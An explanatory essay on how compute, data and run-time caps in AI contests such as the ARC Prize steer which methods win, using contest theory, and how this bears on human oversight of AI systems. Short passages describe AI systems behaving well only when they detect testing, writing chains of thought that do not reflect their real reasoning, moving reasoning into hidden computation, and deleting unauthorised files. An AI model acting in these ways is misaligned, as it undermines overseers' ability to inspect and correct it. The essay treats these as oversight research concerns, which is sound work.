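# How resource caps in competitions steer which AI capabilities get developed

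## Capped competitions and what oversight of an AI system needs

In an AI competition, organisers set a problem, publish a scoring rule, and pay or honour the entrants whose systems score best. Many also impose caps, which are fixed upper limits on the resources an entry may use, such as computing power, memory, data or money. Caps are usually meant to keep a contest fair and affordable, but they also change which approaches are worthwhile for entrants, and so may change which methods people develop. If so, organisers might be able to use caps to favour AI systems that people can oversee more easily.

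### Inducement prizes

Most of these competitions are inducement prizes, which a sponsor announces in advance for reaching a stated goal. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) contrasts them with the more common awards for outstanding work already done. Inducement prizes include the British government's eighteenth-century prize for finding a ship's longitude at sea and the $25,000 prize that drew Charles Lindbergh across the Atlantic in 1927. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) mentions an early example from machine learning, the Netflix Prize for better predictions of which films people would like.

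A sponsor can pay the first entrant to reach a target or the best entrant at a deadline. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, associates the race to a target with speed, and the deadline format with quality and novelty but also more complex judging. AI competitions mostly use deadlines and rely on automatic scoring for much of the judging.

The standard argument for prizes is that the sponsor names the goal and leaves the method open, which attracts people whom a grant committee would never have picked. Caps fit this argument only partly, because they leave the goal unchanged but rule out some methods. The organiser still does not have to know which of the remaining methods is best.

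### From task to final ranking

*How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes the usual arrangement. Entrants receive a training set with answers and a test set without them. They build a system on the training data, submit predictions for the test data and receive a score. The organisers split the test set into two parts. Scores on one part determine the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the contest. Only scores on the other part, the private test set, determine the final ranking. Entrants who upload predictions have the private test questions but never learn the answers. In a stricter design, entrants upload a program for the organisers to run and never see the private questions.

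The two rankings can differ a great deal. On Kaggle, the largest platform for such contests, an entrant could lead the public leaderboard for a month and still finish last, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025). The paper describes a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales in which many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by about 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected June sales to rise as in earlier years. Sales in June 2016 did not follow that pattern, and those teams ranked poorly on the private data.

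In 2026, the Alignment Research Center ran a capped competition, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the contest platform AIcrowd. The center studies how to keep advanced AI under human control and has no connection with the ARC Prize discussed below. Entrants write an algorithm that receives all the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and must estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. A "white-box" method works from the weights instead.

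AIcrowd limits each entry by counting its arithmetic operations. In the scoring rule it first published, an entry's result on one network is

score = error × max(0.5, C/B),

where the error is the mean squared difference from a high-precision reference, C is the computation used, B is the budget, and lower is better. An entry with an error of 0.010 that spends its whole budget scores 0.010. If it reaches the same error with half the budget it scores 0.005, and with a tenth of the budget it still scores 0.005, because the discount stops at one half. An entry that overspends has its answer for that network replaced with zeros. So the contest combines a hard cap with a price on computation below the cap. After the deadline the organisers run one chosen entry per team on fresh networks, and only that run counts for the main prizes.

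### What organisers cap, and why

Caps can apply at different stages. A training cap limits the compute, time or data used to build a system. OpenAI's contest Parameter Golf limited training to ten minutes on eight H100 chips and also capped model size, requiring the weights and training code to fit into 16 megabytes, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. A run-time cap limits what the finished system may use while the organisers test it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an entry in one track of the 2026 ARC Prize, a contest on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, ran for twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors.

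BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) caps the training corpus at 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. BabyLM now also limits cumulative exposure, the total amount of text the model processes, which *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes from corpus size. A model that goes through a 10-million-word corpus ten times has an exposure of 100 million words.

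Caps on the number of submissions limit how much entrants can learn about the test data from their scores. Each score reveals a little, and someone with unlimited attempts could recover the answers by trial and error. The *Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (2024) allowed five predictions a day for a month, scored on a fifth of the data, and then three in total for the final ranking.

The last common limit is on network access. ARC Prize cuts entries off from the internet during evaluation, which excludes any system that relies on a commercial model running on its developer's servers. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence is less strict in its track for AI models. IOAI (2026) requires organisations to declare whether a run used the internet, search tools or code execution.

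Organisers don't have to impose such limits. The *MARS2 2025 Challenge on Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) allowed commercial models of any size, to give participants as much freedom as possible. Organisers can also set a gate, a condition that an entry must meet to count, whatever its score. For example, ARC Prize requires prizewinners to publish their code.

Organisers most readily cite fairness as the reason for caps. AIcrowd counts operations instead of seconds so that faster hardware brings no advantage. Gul and colleagues limit repeated passes over the data partly because earlier results linked more compute with better scores, which favoured well-funded groups. Organisers cite cost almost as readily, since either the entrant or the host has to pay for every run. Caps also make results easier to reproduce, because a small group can repeat a small training run. When entrants submit code instead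 of predictions, the organisers can rerun it themselves, a benefit that *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) notes. Some organisers also value efficiency for its own sake. BabyLM, for example, exists largely to find out how a system can learn language from little text.

A cap covers only what organisers can count, and entrants can always shift their effort to some uncapped input. Gul and colleagues chose not to cap compute in BabyLM, partly because counting arithmetic operations is technically harder than counting words and might put people off entering. They accept that rich groups can still afford more trial runs before settling on a final recipe. The Alignment Research Center, which did count operations in its contest, warned entrants that its counter was easy to cheat. In the first phase, organisers counted any computation done outside the counter against entrants according to the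 time it took; in the second, they prohibited it.

### What it takes to oversee an AI system

Oversight of an AI system means that people, or tools they have reason to trust, can tell what it is doing and can correct or stop it. At least four properties help with this, and a system may have one without the others.

The most familiar aid to oversight is reasoning that a person or a monitoring program can read. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from what is observable, including the chain of thought. The value of this text depends on whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, because a model can also write a tidy explanation for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

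Checkable output requires less trust in the AI system. The answer comes with evidence that a simple program can verify, such as a formal proof, so the overseer does not need to understand how the system found the answer. But somebody must first state precisely what counts as correct, and a proof that a program meets its specification does not protect against a danger the specification left out.

Oversight also needs internals that people can inspect, meaning the weights of a network and the numbers that pass through it as it runs. The White-Box Estimation Challenge is meant to address this need. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the example of finding out whether a system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not settle the matter, since a highly intelligent system might recognise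 that it was being tested and behave well. Methods that work from the internals might do better. Access to the weights is not enough, however. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

The remaining property is that the system acts under human supervision. It keeps to its permissions, asks before taking a consequential step, and stops when someone tells it to. This depends at least as much on training and the software around the model as on how the model computes.

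A system can have one of these properties without the others. A network may find a proof that passes checking, even though nobody can follow the process that produced it. An agent may explain itself clearly while deleting files that nobody authorised it to touch. A very small network may be comparatively easy for researchers to analyse internally but write down no reasoning.

There is some reason to hope that efficiency and oversight go together, and Case and Danger argue this strongly in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task, and they describe its reasoning as entirely human-readable. It scored 13.33% on a public set of ARC puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won the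 previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them is only a rough indication of how much the neural system added. Still, the version they entered for a high score included an opaque component, and a contest that ranks by score alone gives entrants no reason to leave one out.

Society also oversees who can build powerful AI, partly by tracking large amounts of compute. Governments can find and count the chips and data centres that supply it, but methods that need less compute weaken this tracking. A capped contest could therefore produce systems that are easier to inspect individually but harder to track as a whole.

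### Two questions, and the evidence for each

Whether a cap changes which methods win is a separate question from whether that change improves any of the properties above, though people often treat a yes to the first as a yes to the second. The White-Box Estimation Challenge shows why they should not. Without a budget, sampling would win it trivially, because enough random inputs drive the error towards zero. The cap was therefore necessary for methods based on the weights to have a chance, but it was not enough. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, although the Alignment Research Center had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The organisers wrote this before the private re-evaluation of that phase was complete, so it describes strong entries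 in general, not the confirmed winners. For the second phase they made the test networks four times wider and half as deep, to make one family of white-box methods more competitive.

A prize for oversight itself would be hard to score. According to the National Academies, one of the European Commission's tests for whether a topic suits an inducement prize is whether the results can be verified against objective standards. Organisers can count megabytes and processor hours, but readability has no comparable unit, which is much of the appeal of using a cap to promote oversight indirectly.

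Contest theory predicts how entrants will shift their effort when a rule changes, provided that they respond to incentives as the model assumes, but it doesn't predict how large the effect is in practice. Records of capped competitions show what entrants built, but there is usually no uncapped contest from the same time to compare them with. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on one ARC Prize track rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The openly available models that entrants could build on also improved over that period, so the scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from the rules.

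Comparing public and private leaderboards shows whether a score holds up on new data. This matters for both questions because an inflated score can make the wrong method look like the winner. The comparison doesn't test whether anyone could oversee the system that produced the score.

The history of prizes covers real inventions over long periods, mostly in fields far from software. The persistent problem is measuring additionality, the invention a prize causes beyond what would have happened anyway. In 2007 the National Research Council presented its own list of the strengths and weaknesses of prizes as hypotheses, because experience was so limited. Nearly twenty years later Challenge Works, which has good reason to favor prizes, still finds only a few studies with a convincing account of what would have happened without one. It adds that these studies point to positive effects. Experiments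 that assign contest rules at random can identify cause and effect, though usually on short tasks with modest rewards.

Evidence on whether a rule helps oversight has to come from elsewhere. Contests that demanded proofs or supervised behaviour show whether entrants can meet such a demand and how much performance they lose by doing so. Laboratory measurements can test directly whether smaller or cheaper systems are easier to read, check or inspect. But most of the systems measured did not come from competitions, so the claim that a contest rule leads to systems that are easier to oversee remains an inference from combining the two kinds of evidence.

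## What contest theory predicts about caps

Contest theory is the branch of economics that models how much effort rivals put in when only the best of them win a prize. In its models, entrants weigh what each effort requires against how much it improves their chances. Under that assumption, a cap can change which method scores best, how hard rivals compete, which inputs they try to save, and how much they work on qualities that nobody scores.

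### Which method wins

Suppose entrants can choose between two ways of solving a set of puzzles. Method A searches through many candidate solutions, so it improves with spending. It scores 40 points at $0.10 a task and gains 10 points each time spending rises tenfold. At a cost of c dollars a task,

A's score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(c / 0.10).

Method B costs less than $0.10 a task and always scores 55, because extra computation doesn't improve it. Method A scores 43 under a cap of $0.20, so B wins, but it scores 60 and wins under a cap of $10. The methods tie at a cap of about $3.16, where 10 × log₁₀(c / 0.10) equals 15.

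An organiser who lowers the cap from $10 to $0.20 therefore changes the winner without changing the puzzles, the scoring rule or the goal. Lowering it from $2 to $0.20 would lower A's score by 10 points, but B would win either way. Moving the cap changes the winning method only if the methods' score curves cross and the cap moves past the crossing. An organiser who runs each entry once, at the cap, can't tell from the results whether the curves cross.

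Dollar caps also loosen as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell sixteenfold, $0.20 would buy what $3.20 buys in the example, and A would win again. A cap on arithmetic operations, like the one in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, avoids this problem.

Entrants may keep using the method a cap favored even after the cap is raised or removed. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) revisits a 1969 argument by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that technical progress is often local, improving the technique in use and similar ones but not the alternatives. Suppose a year of contests under the $0.20 cap raises B from 55 to 60 points while nobody works on A. The crossing then moves from $3.16 to $10, so B would win contests with caps between those two amounts, which it would have lost a year earlier. The effect is weaker if work on one method helps the other. For example,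 if both methods run on the same language model and entrants improve that model, both scores may rise and the crossing may hardly move.

### How hard rivals compete

Che and Gale (1998) showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that a limit on spending can increase spending. They modelled two lobbyists competing for a political favour, and suggested that the result also applies to research and development.

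Their model is an all-pay auction, in which the higher spender wins but both rivals lose what they spent. Let the prize be worth 10 to the stronger rival and 4 to the weaker one. The weaker rival will never spend more than 4, so the stronger one never needs to either. Neither can settle on a predictable amount, because the other would then slightly outspend it or give up. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random:

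- The stronger rival picks an amount evenly between 0 and 4. By spending b, the weaker rival wins with probability b/4, so its expected gain is 4 × b/4 − b = 0 whatever it spends.
- The weaker rival spends nothing with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks evenly between 0 and 4. The stronger rival's expected gain is then 10 × (0.6 + b/10) − b = 6 for any positive b up to 4.

The stronger rival spends 2 on average and the weaker one 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, for a total of 2.8. In general, if the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger rival and v₂ to the weaker one, their average total spending is v₂(v₁ + v₂) / 2v₁.

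Now suppose the organiser caps spending at 1.9. If both rivals spend the full 1.9, they tie and each wins half the time. The weaker rival expects to gain 4/2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the stronger one 10/2 − 1.9 = 3.1. A rival that spent less would certainly lose, and the rules forbid spending more, so both stay at the cap. Total spending rises to 3.8 because the stronger rival can no longer discourage the weaker one by threatening to outspend it.

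A cap raises total spending only if it is between 1.4 and 2. Under any cap below 2, both rivals spend the full amount, so the total is twice the cap, and a cap of 1.4 only matches the uncapped total of 2.8. Caps between 2 and 4 leave expected spending unchanged. A cap that raises spending also lowers the stronger rival's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, so the average value of the prize to the winner falls from 8.8 to 7.

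Rivals in an AI contest usually compete for the same money and differ mainly in ability. The same mathematics applies, because a team that values the prize at 4 and produces a unit of effort for 0.4 behaves like one that values it at 10 and pays 1 per unit. The result then concerns total effort instead of total spending.

The model also assumes two risk-neutral rivals who know each other's valuations of the prize, a judge who always rewards the higher spender, and a limit that nobody can exceed. Research contests differ from it most in what the limit covers. Che and Gale cap everything that helps a rival win, whereas a run-time cap leaves entrants free to spend on staff, training and failed experiments. A run-time cap can therefore level rivals only as far as they would have differed in run-time spending.

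A cap's effect also depends on how rigid it is. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, considered limits that rivals can exceed at a higher cost, for instance by spending in less efficient ways. They found that such a cap does not increase spending. In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) summarised the finding as no effect at all. AI entrants who can replace capped computation with more expensive work elsewhere may be closer to this case than to that of a rigid cap.

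Organisers also usually set a cap before they know who will enter. According to *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a lower cap can raise total spending by a particular set of rivals, but it always lowers the total expected before the rivals are known. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine found that if the politician judging the contest favours one side's position, tightening a cap that already binds always reduces total spending.

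Luck also matters, because the team that works hardest on an AI system does not always get the best score. Fu and Wu found that the conventional advice to level the playing field does not hold in general. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020) are more favourable to caps. In *Optimal Contest Design*, they found that an all-pay auction with a cap can be the best design when the organiser can observe effort without too much noise. A contest with a large, well-made test set is closer to that condition than one that ranks teams on a few test problems.

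A cap may also draw in more rivals. In the uncapped model, only the two rivals who value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third values it at 3.9. Under a cap of 1.25, all three can spend the maximum, for a total of 3.75, and still expect a small gain. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reports a similar pattern in data from US states, where limits on contributions by political action committees increased the number of committees formed, although very strict limits reduced it. The paper attributes this to bargaining between lobbies and politicians, so the data do not confirm the auction model.

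### How many entrants and how many attempts

Some theory favours a very small field, although open entry is standard in AI competitions. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) found that, in a large class of contests, a buyer who wants an innovation does best by inviting only two suppliers. Each supplier develops something and then bids the prize it wants for it. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it. Che and Gale's earlier paper notes that a uniform cap can also do this, because it mainly restrains the favourite.

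Their result applies when nobody can verify effort or quality, the suppliers cannot profit by selling the innovation themselves, and the buyer cannot charge them in advance. AI contests with a private test set do verify one kind of quality, which weakens the case for copying the design. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, reached the opposite recommendation, that an organiser who wants the most effort should admit as many participants as possible. That result assumes that rivals know their own ability but not each other's, and that each extra unit of effort costs them more than the last.

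*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) presents a model closer to how people build AI systems. Each entrant pays for an attempt, sees how good the result is, and decides whether to try again. The best final result wins. If N identical entrants can make unlimited attempts at cost c each for a prize W, each entrant continues until a result falls in the top Nc/W of possible results. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, two entrants each stop at a result in the top 2%, after 50 attempts on average. Ten entrants each stop at a result in the top 10%, after 10 attempts on average. Total expected spending is 100 in both cases. The winning result is slightly better with two entrants, beating 99.3% of possible results on average, against 99.1% with ten.

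A limit on attempts can reverse this advantage. If each entrant gets two almost costless attempts, the organiser gets the best of four results from two entrants and the best of twenty from ten. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that larger fields become optimal when attempts are limited and results have a heavy tail, meaning that a few attempts turn out far better than the rest. An organiser who restricts the number of full training runs may therefore have more reason to keep entry open.

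Adding rivals to a contest can make each entrant stop sooner or persist longer, depending on how much an attempt costs. An influential 1995 paper by the economist Taylor had claimed that more rivals make entrants stop sooner, but Ozdenoren and Erkurt corrected the derivation. Their formula covers two attempts, and entrants may submit the better result. If the prize is 100 and an attempt costs 1, each of two rivals stops after the first attempt only if the result is in the top 10%. With three rivals, it has to be in the top 8%. If an attempt costs 25, a third rival makes everyone less demanding, and they stop at a result in the top 70% instead of the top 60%.

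### Saving the scarce input

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A cap acts like an extreme price rise, since competitors can't buy more of the input than the cap allows at any price.

Teams can respond to a cap partly by shifting their spending, which requires no new techniques. Suppose a team has $100 to divide between training, T, and running the finished system, R, and its score is 10 × log₁₀(T) + 10 × log₁₀(R). Without a cap, it does best to spend $50 on each, and scores 34. If the organiser limits running costs to $5 and the team still spends $50 on training, it scores 24. If it moves the spare $45 into training, it scores 26.8. This recovers over a quarter of the lost points and almost doubles spending on training, while total spending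 stays at $100.

The direction of invention can change as well. *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2001) reviews models from the 1960s in which a firm must improve one input's productivity more slowly to improve another's faster. The firm chooses the mix that cuts costs fastest, so it concentrates on the input with the larger share of costs. Suppose, for illustration, that the squares of the two yearly percentage improvements must add up to 100. If each input accounts for half of costs, the firm improves each by 7.1%. If one accounts for 80%, the firm improves it by 9.7% and the other by 2.4%.

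In Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, inventors earn more from a technology that suits a plentiful input, because there is more of the input to use it with. This market size effect works against the price effect that Hicks described, which favors saving the scarce input. If the plentiful input can easily replace the scarce one, scarcity hardly raises the price of what the scarce input produces, and inventors concentrate on the plentiful input. In a contest with a run-time cap, entrants should therefore work mainly on training where training can replace run-time computation. Where it cannot, they should work on getting more from each run-time operation.

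In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010), scarcity encourages innovation overall if new technology lowers the value of an extra unit of the scarce input, and discourages it if new technology raises that value. Suppose the developers of Method A, the search method in the first example, can either improve its search, so that each tenfold increase in spending adds 15 points instead of 10, or improve its training, which would add 5 points at any level of spending. At $10 a task, better search adds 10 points and is the better project. Under a $0.20 cap, it adds only 1.5, so the developers should choose training. A run-time cap discourages work on search because better search makes extra computation more valuable.

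The economic models concern whole markets, and a contest is usually a small part of one. In Acemoglu's 2014 model, rich countries do all the research and design technology for their plentiful skilled workers. Poorer countries copy the technology, although it suits them less well. Entrants in a capped contest may be in a similar position if they start from open-weight models that companies designed for customers with larger budgets. A modest prize could then change how entrants adapt those models without affecting what the companies build.

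### Qualities that nobody scores

Saving computation can raise an entrant's score, but making a system readable often doesn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how pay affects such unrewarded work. When a job has several parts, pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Their opening example is proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in order to drill the skills on the test.

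Suppose a team has ten weeks before a deadline. Each week spent on accuracy adds two points to its score, and a week spent on readability adds none. A team that cares only about winning will spend all ten weeks on accuracy. It would willingly divide its time only if the last week on each task brought the same return. An organiser who cannot measure readability cannot reward it, and so can equalise the returns only by not rewarding accuracy either.

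Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a version of this for a home-building contract. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these qualities, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even when the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes the builder's cost depends only on total time worked, and the builder will do some work without a bonus. If readability is essential but nobody can measure it, the same reasoning favours a grant over a prize for accuracy.

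The conclusion changes if work on one task makes the other easier. In a simplified version of their formula, with two equally valuable tasks, similar costs and no measurement error, the best reward for a unit of measured work is 1 − k, where k is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of a little more work on the other. If k is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, because a stronger one would draw too much effort away from the unmeasured task. If k is −0.5, the best reward is 1.5, because it also increases work on the unmeasured task. The argument that efficiency contests promote oversight holds only if k is negative, meaning that making a system compact also makes it easier to read or inspect, and theory cannot settle whether it does.

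Employers can also influence unmeasured work by restricting the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of offices that ban personal phone calls, which is easier to enforce than limiting them to 2% of working hours. Employees with fewer attractive alternatives give more attention to the main job. A run-time cap similarly stops a team from using heavy computation. But the team will put the time it saves into whatever else raises its score, and it has no reason to choose readability.

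Another of their results suggests giving tasks that are easy to measure to one person and tasks that are hard to measure to another, so that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks do not draw effort from the rest. An organiser could offer a prize for accuracy and pay separate reviewers a fixed fee to study how well people can oversee the entries. This would produce better information about the systems, but it could not make up for a builder's decision to use an opaque design.

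### A cap, a gate and a weighted score

If organisers can measure readability at least roughly, they do not have to rely on a cap. They can make a minimum level a gate, or include readability in the score. Consider three imaginary systems, with accuracy and readability each out of 100:

- A large opaque system has accuracy 80 and readability 20, and costs $5 a task.
- An explaining system, which writes out its reasoning, has accuracy 70 and readability 80, and costs $2 a task.
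- A small opaque system has accuracy 65 and readability 10, and costs $0.10 a task.

| Rule | Winner | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | Large opaque system | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy, with a cap of $3 a task | Explaining system | 70 | 80 |
| Accuracy, with a cap of $0.20 a task | Small opaque system | 65 | 10 |
| Accuracy, with a gate at readability 60 | Explaining system | 70 | 80 |
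| Accuracy + 0.1 × readability | Large opaque system | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy + 0.25 × readability | Explaining system | 70 | 80 |

The $3 cap selects the readable system only because that system happens to cost less than the large one and score higher than the small one. A $0.20 cap selects the least readable of the three. To choose a cap that favours readability, the organiser would have to know how cost and readability are related among the likely entries, which is hard to know in advance and may change once entrants respond to the rule.

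A gate guarantees a minimum if the measurement is sound, but it does not reward exceeding that minimum. If the builders of the explaining system could gain accuracy by letting readability fall from 80 to 60, they would. If the threshold is too strict, good teams may stay away or nobody may qualify.

A weighted score rewards every improvement in readability but also lets entrants give up readability for accuracy. In the example, the explaining system beats the large opaque one if the weight on readability is above one-sixth. With a weight of 0.25, the explaining system scores 90 in total, so a new system with accuracy 95 and no readability would still beat it, although that system would fail the gate. An organiser who requires some readability and wants more could combine a gate with a weighted score.

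Both rules give entrants an incentive to satisfy the measurement instead of its purpose. A panel that rates explanations, for example, may reward text that is merely fluent. Entrants cannot game a cap this way because it does not measure readability.

### Predictions for AI contests

A run-time cap should discourage long written reasoning, because a language model uses computation for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens then costs $0.10, and one of 50,000 costs $0.50. Under a $0.20 cap, an entrant can afford two of the shorter chains but none of the longer ones. The entrant may shorten the text, train the model to answer more directly, or use latent reasoning, in which intermediate steps stay in the network's internal numbers and never become text. Each of these could leave an overseer with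 less to read, although a shorter chain of thought might also be clearer.

The prediction depends on what the organiser counts toward the cap. If written reasoning and hidden computation count equally, entrants should use whichever gains more points per operation. If only tokens count, hidden computation is uncapped, and entrants have a much stronger incentive to move their reasoning there.

A cap on model size should instead reward using the same weights several times. A network normally passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weights. An entrant with room for only four layers can run them three times in succession to get twelve layers of processing. The extra passes don't count toward the size cap, so entrants can substitute computation for storage. A time limit, such as the ten minutes of training in Parameter Golf, makes reuse less attractive because every pass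 takes time. Reuse could make oversight easier or harder. Researchers would have fewer weights to examine, but each weight would take part in several stages of the computation, and none of those stages would appear as text.

Organisers could test whether the ranking of methods depends on the cap by running the same entries under several caps. If the ranking changes, the cap affects which existing methods win. If the ranking stays the same but new entries differ from those in earlier years, probably either entrants have changed how they develop systems in response to the cap, or the models they started from have changed. To separate these explanations, organisers would need records of training compute and abandoned experiments, as well as the final programs. These records would also show whether a run-time cap had reduced total computation or moved it into training.

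## Limits on running a system: the ARC Prize and similar contests

The ARC Prize has capped run time and banned internet access since 2024, so its results show what entrants built under one kind of limit over three years. Harder puzzles and better open-weight models also affected the scores, but some entrants tried several models or methods under identical limits, and their results help separate these effects from the effect of the cap.

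### The puzzles and the limits

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. No two puzzles share a rule. The rules need only basic ideas, such as counting or recognising an object, which children typically acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 contest used ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder for AI, although each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public.

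In 2026 the organisers added a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. An agent, meaning a system that acts and responds to the results, has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. An agent may think about a move for as long as the time limit allows, but every wasted move lowers its score.

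In 2024, an entry could run for 12 hours on one P100 graphics processor, at a cost of about $10 (Chollet, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the later limit as $50 of compute for 120 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, this has meant 12 hours on four L4 processors. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives that budget for both the best 2025 score and its own 2026 runs. A single run covers 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. Half of the puzzles set the public leaderboard and the other half decide the prizes. The organisers call the leaderboard half "semi-private" because they also use it to test commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that offline entries to the ARC-AGI-3 track had one graphics processor for nine hours.

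| Contest | Run-time limit | Winner | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | One P100, 12 hours | The ARChitects | 53.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s, 12 hours | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s, 12 hours | Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | One RTX PRO 6000, nine hours | Tufa Labs | 72.56% |

The 2025 winner cost $0.20 a puzzle. Over 240 puzzles that comes to $48, so the entry probably used nearly all its allowance.

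### What the offline and open-source rules exclude

The internet ban rules out commercial models, however little they cost to run, so entrants have to bring an open-weight model or train their own. The ban applies only when the organisers run the entries, so entrants can still use commercial models during development. Case and Danger, for example, used Anthropic's Claude models for help with code and research.

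In late 2025, the $50 spending limit would have excluded the leading commercial models at the settings the organisers tested, even without the internet ban. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. At those prices, 120 puzzles would have cost $264 and $97 respectively.

Prizewinners must publish their code, and in 2024 this rule excluded the top entry. A team called MindsAI had the highest private score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to the puzzles, and admitted that its incentives did not quite suit such teams. A startup that hopes to sell its method may well value secrecy at more than $25,000. MindsAI published the following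 year, when it came third with 12.64%.

The rule also gave each year's entrants the previous winner's code. NVARC built on the ARChitects' system in 2025, and Nguyen and Trinh built on NVARC's in 2026, as did Case and Danger. That probably sped up progress on one family of methods. It could also have kept people working on that family after a better one became available, as the theory of localised technical progress would predict, but by 2026 strong entries were using quite different designs.

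### How the winning methods changed

The ARChitects won in 2024 with test-time training, in which a system updates its weights on the examples of a test puzzle before answering it. An ordinary network keeps the same weights for every question. The system creates more examples from the puzzle's three or so solved pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It can then hide the answer to one pair and train the network to predict it from the others. After brief training, the network specialises in that puzzle.

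The rest of the ARChitects' system, as Nguyen and Trinh describe it, was a language model that writes grids as text. The system searched for every answer above a certain probability. It then ranked these candidates by how probable they were when the puzzle was rotated or reflected, because an answer based on the real rule should be probable in every orientation.

NVARC's two members, both researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, kept this design in 2025 and put much of their effort into training data. They generated large numbers of artificial puzzles, trained a model of about 4 billion parameters on 3.26 million samples, and then applied test-time training to each hidden puzzle. The cap doesn't cover data generation, which happens before the organisers' run. This fits the prediction that entrants facing a run-time cap will move effort into training, but the evidence is weak because better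 training data would also have helped without a cap.

More artificial data did not always help, even when the rules did not limit it. Nguyen and Trinh built a corpus of 12,000 puzzle rules and 95,993 puzzles, checking that each rule behaved differently from the others and that simple shortcuts could not solve the puzzles. They trained versions of NVARC's model on artificial puzzles, but none beat the version they trained on 1,920 real ones.

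Test-time training and search both use a lot of run-time computation, and the cap limited how much was available for each puzzle. The rules more likely influenced the early winners indirectly, by confining entrants to small open-weight models, which had more to gain from specialising on each puzzle than a large commercial model would.

In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. Three other teams passed 85%, the target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Chen also took the contest's first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* credits the year's results overall to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. The highest-scoring system described in the other entrants' papers, Frieder's, reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used a language model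 that writes programs and tests them, with no weight training on the individual puzzles.

### Four designs that fit the limits

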